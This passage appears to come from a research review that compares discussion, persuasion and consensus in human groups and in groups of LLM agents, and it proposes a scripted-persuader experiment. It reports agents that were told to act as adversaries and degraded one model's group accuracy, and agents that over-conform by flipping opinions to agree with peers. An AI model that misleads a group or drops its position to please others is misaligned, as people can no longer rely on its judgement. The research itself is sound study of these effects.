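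Discussion raised accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5% among people and from 0.8% to 23.3% among the GPT-4.1 agents. When members had all the facts from the start, 60.4% of people and 73.3% of agents were right. Discussion therefore closed about 54% of the gap between initial accuracy and accuracy with all the facts for people, but only 31% for the agents. The agents were better than people at using the facts but worse at getting them from each other.

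Li and colleagues then instructed one of the four agents to act as an adversary. Accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2% with GPT-4.1 and from 0% to 27.8% with GPT-5 mini, but it fell from 88.9% to 30.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two results resemble Nemeth's finding that a dissenter can improve a group's thinking without being right. Gemini's groups were already sharing what they knew, and the adversary apparently interfered with that. The researchers did not put an adversary in the human groups, so these results have no human comparison.

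### Questions without a right answer

Shao also replayed five classroom discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 students in all. This time the agents held on to their views longer than the students did. The eight students with job-hunting experience and the 12 without it were 2.59 points apart on a combined measure of five ratings before reading about the subject, and 0.60 apart after the discussion. The agents closed only about a third as much of the gap.

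Some of the students' movement came from the reading they did before any discussion. The agents started with the views the students held after that reading, and from that point they converged about a quarter as much as the students did. Reminding the agents of their original opinions on every turn made them converge more, the opposite of what one would expect. The study had five groups and one run for each version, so Shao describes these results without generalizing from them.

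Much larger studies of opinions suggest the opposite. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, had 2,788 Americans discuss 107 controversial topics in groups of four. Each participant chatted with the other three in turn and gave a private opinion on a six-point scale before and after the chats. The researchers then built an agent for each participant, using that person's background, first opinion, stated reasons and first public post.

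In the groups held out for testing, the spread (standard deviation) of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 points among people and by 0.34 among agents running Llama 3.1 8B. Public posts showed the same pattern, but the difference was small compared with its margin of error. One person who thought the mainstream news was biased still said so in the last round, while the agent in that person's place announced "a change of heart" and moved from one end of the scale to the other.

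After Chuang and colleagues trained the model on transcripts of other human groups, the private spread fell by only 0.06. Training can therefore reduce the model's excessive agreement. The same training also brought two other small models closer to people, though none matched individual changes of opinion well.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, showed LLM agents the same peer opinions that 341 people had seen in an earlier experiment on political statements. They measured influence as the correlation between how far the peers' average was from a participant's first rating and how far the participant's rating then moved. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of 12 open models, and the difference was significant for eight. The remaining model, Qwen3 4B, showed no peer influence.

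However, both quantities subtract the first rating, so random variation in that rating produces some correlation by itself. The agents' first ratings were also a poor match for those of the people they represented, so the comparison kept the peers the same but not the starting points.

*To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) had agents read the discussions of 187 human groups and elect a leader for each, as the 748 participants had done, but without any discussion of their own. When names and genders were visible, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the same leader as the people in 46% of groups, compared with 25% by chance. Claude Haiku 3.5 rarely matched the human choice, but the leaders its groups elected scored only 2% below the group's best member on a survival task, compared with 14.5% for the leaders people elected. The study used human transcripts because conversations written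 by models drifted away from anything the people had said. This kept the discussions identical, but it meant the agents could not reply to a persuader.

### Agents placed in human groups

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired participants at random for 40 rounds of describing the same abstract shape. Some participants were people, and others were agents running Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can read images. After each round, each partner saw the other's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were.

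Final descriptions were 8% more alike than in groups of people only when agents made up one eighth of the members, but 23% less alike at one third and 14.5% less alike at one half. Agreement recovered at three quarters, but in those groups the people had adopted the agents' way of describing the shape. Groups with few agents described a sitting rabbit, while those with many described triangles and squares.

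When agents made up one third of the group, Chen and colleagues also told them to stick more firmly to their own descriptions. Agreement fell by a further 9.6%, but the agents' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions more than doubled relative to their influence on the wording. This partly supports Moscovici's view that persistence brings influence, although here it also left the group more divided. Only three agents took part in the one-eighth condition, too few to say much about what a single agent can do.

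People were at first reluctant to adopt descriptions from partners they took to be AI. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) found something similar in 24 Korean groups of three senior members and one junior. When an AI system passed on the junior member's views, the seniors discounted the messages as machine-written. A fair comparison would have to give the persuader the same apparent identity for people and for models.

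### A matched test of a lone persuader

Lee and Lee's experiment, in which one chatbot opposed the participant and two agreed, provides the human half of a comparison between people and models. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a second account of the experiment, reports that some participants dismissed the supportive chatbots as "yes-men" and thought the dissenter more independent. A researcher could complete the comparison by putting a model in the participant's place, but the chatbots wrote their messages live, so no two participants, human or model, would read the same argument.

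A better design would script the persuader. Each group could have four unscripted members, either all people or all copies of one model, and one persuader with a neutral name. The persuader would open with the same argument every time, choose from a fixed set of replies to common objections, and never change position. People and models would have the same number of turns.

The four free members should start from the same answer, which each should have reached alone. Shao's agents show what happens when a prompt supplies the answer instead. The disguised cards would suit this because models often get them wrong and cannot rely on a memorized solution.

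The persuader would have to be right in some groups and wrong in others, because otherwise a group that gives way to anyone would look the same as one that recognizes a good argument. In some groups, the persuader would argue for the correct cards to four members who had chosen the tempting ones. In the others, the persuader would argue for the tempting cards to four members who had solved the task. Finding people who had solved it would take some effort, because only about 11% of the participants in Shao's sample solved the original cards alone.

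In comparison groups, an ordinary fifth member who shares the majority's answer would replace the persuader. This control matters most when a model tends to correct itself. With the original cards and DeepSeek's reasoning mode, 91% of groups ended up right without any contact, so a persuader could raise that share by at most 9 percentage points.

At the end, each member would answer privately, which would help separate compliance from conversion. Each would then solve a new problem with the same logic, to show whether they had understood the argument. If a persuader won over 50% of human groups and 70% of model groups, a researcher would need about 93 groups of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researcher would need more groups after subtracting the changes in the comparison groups.
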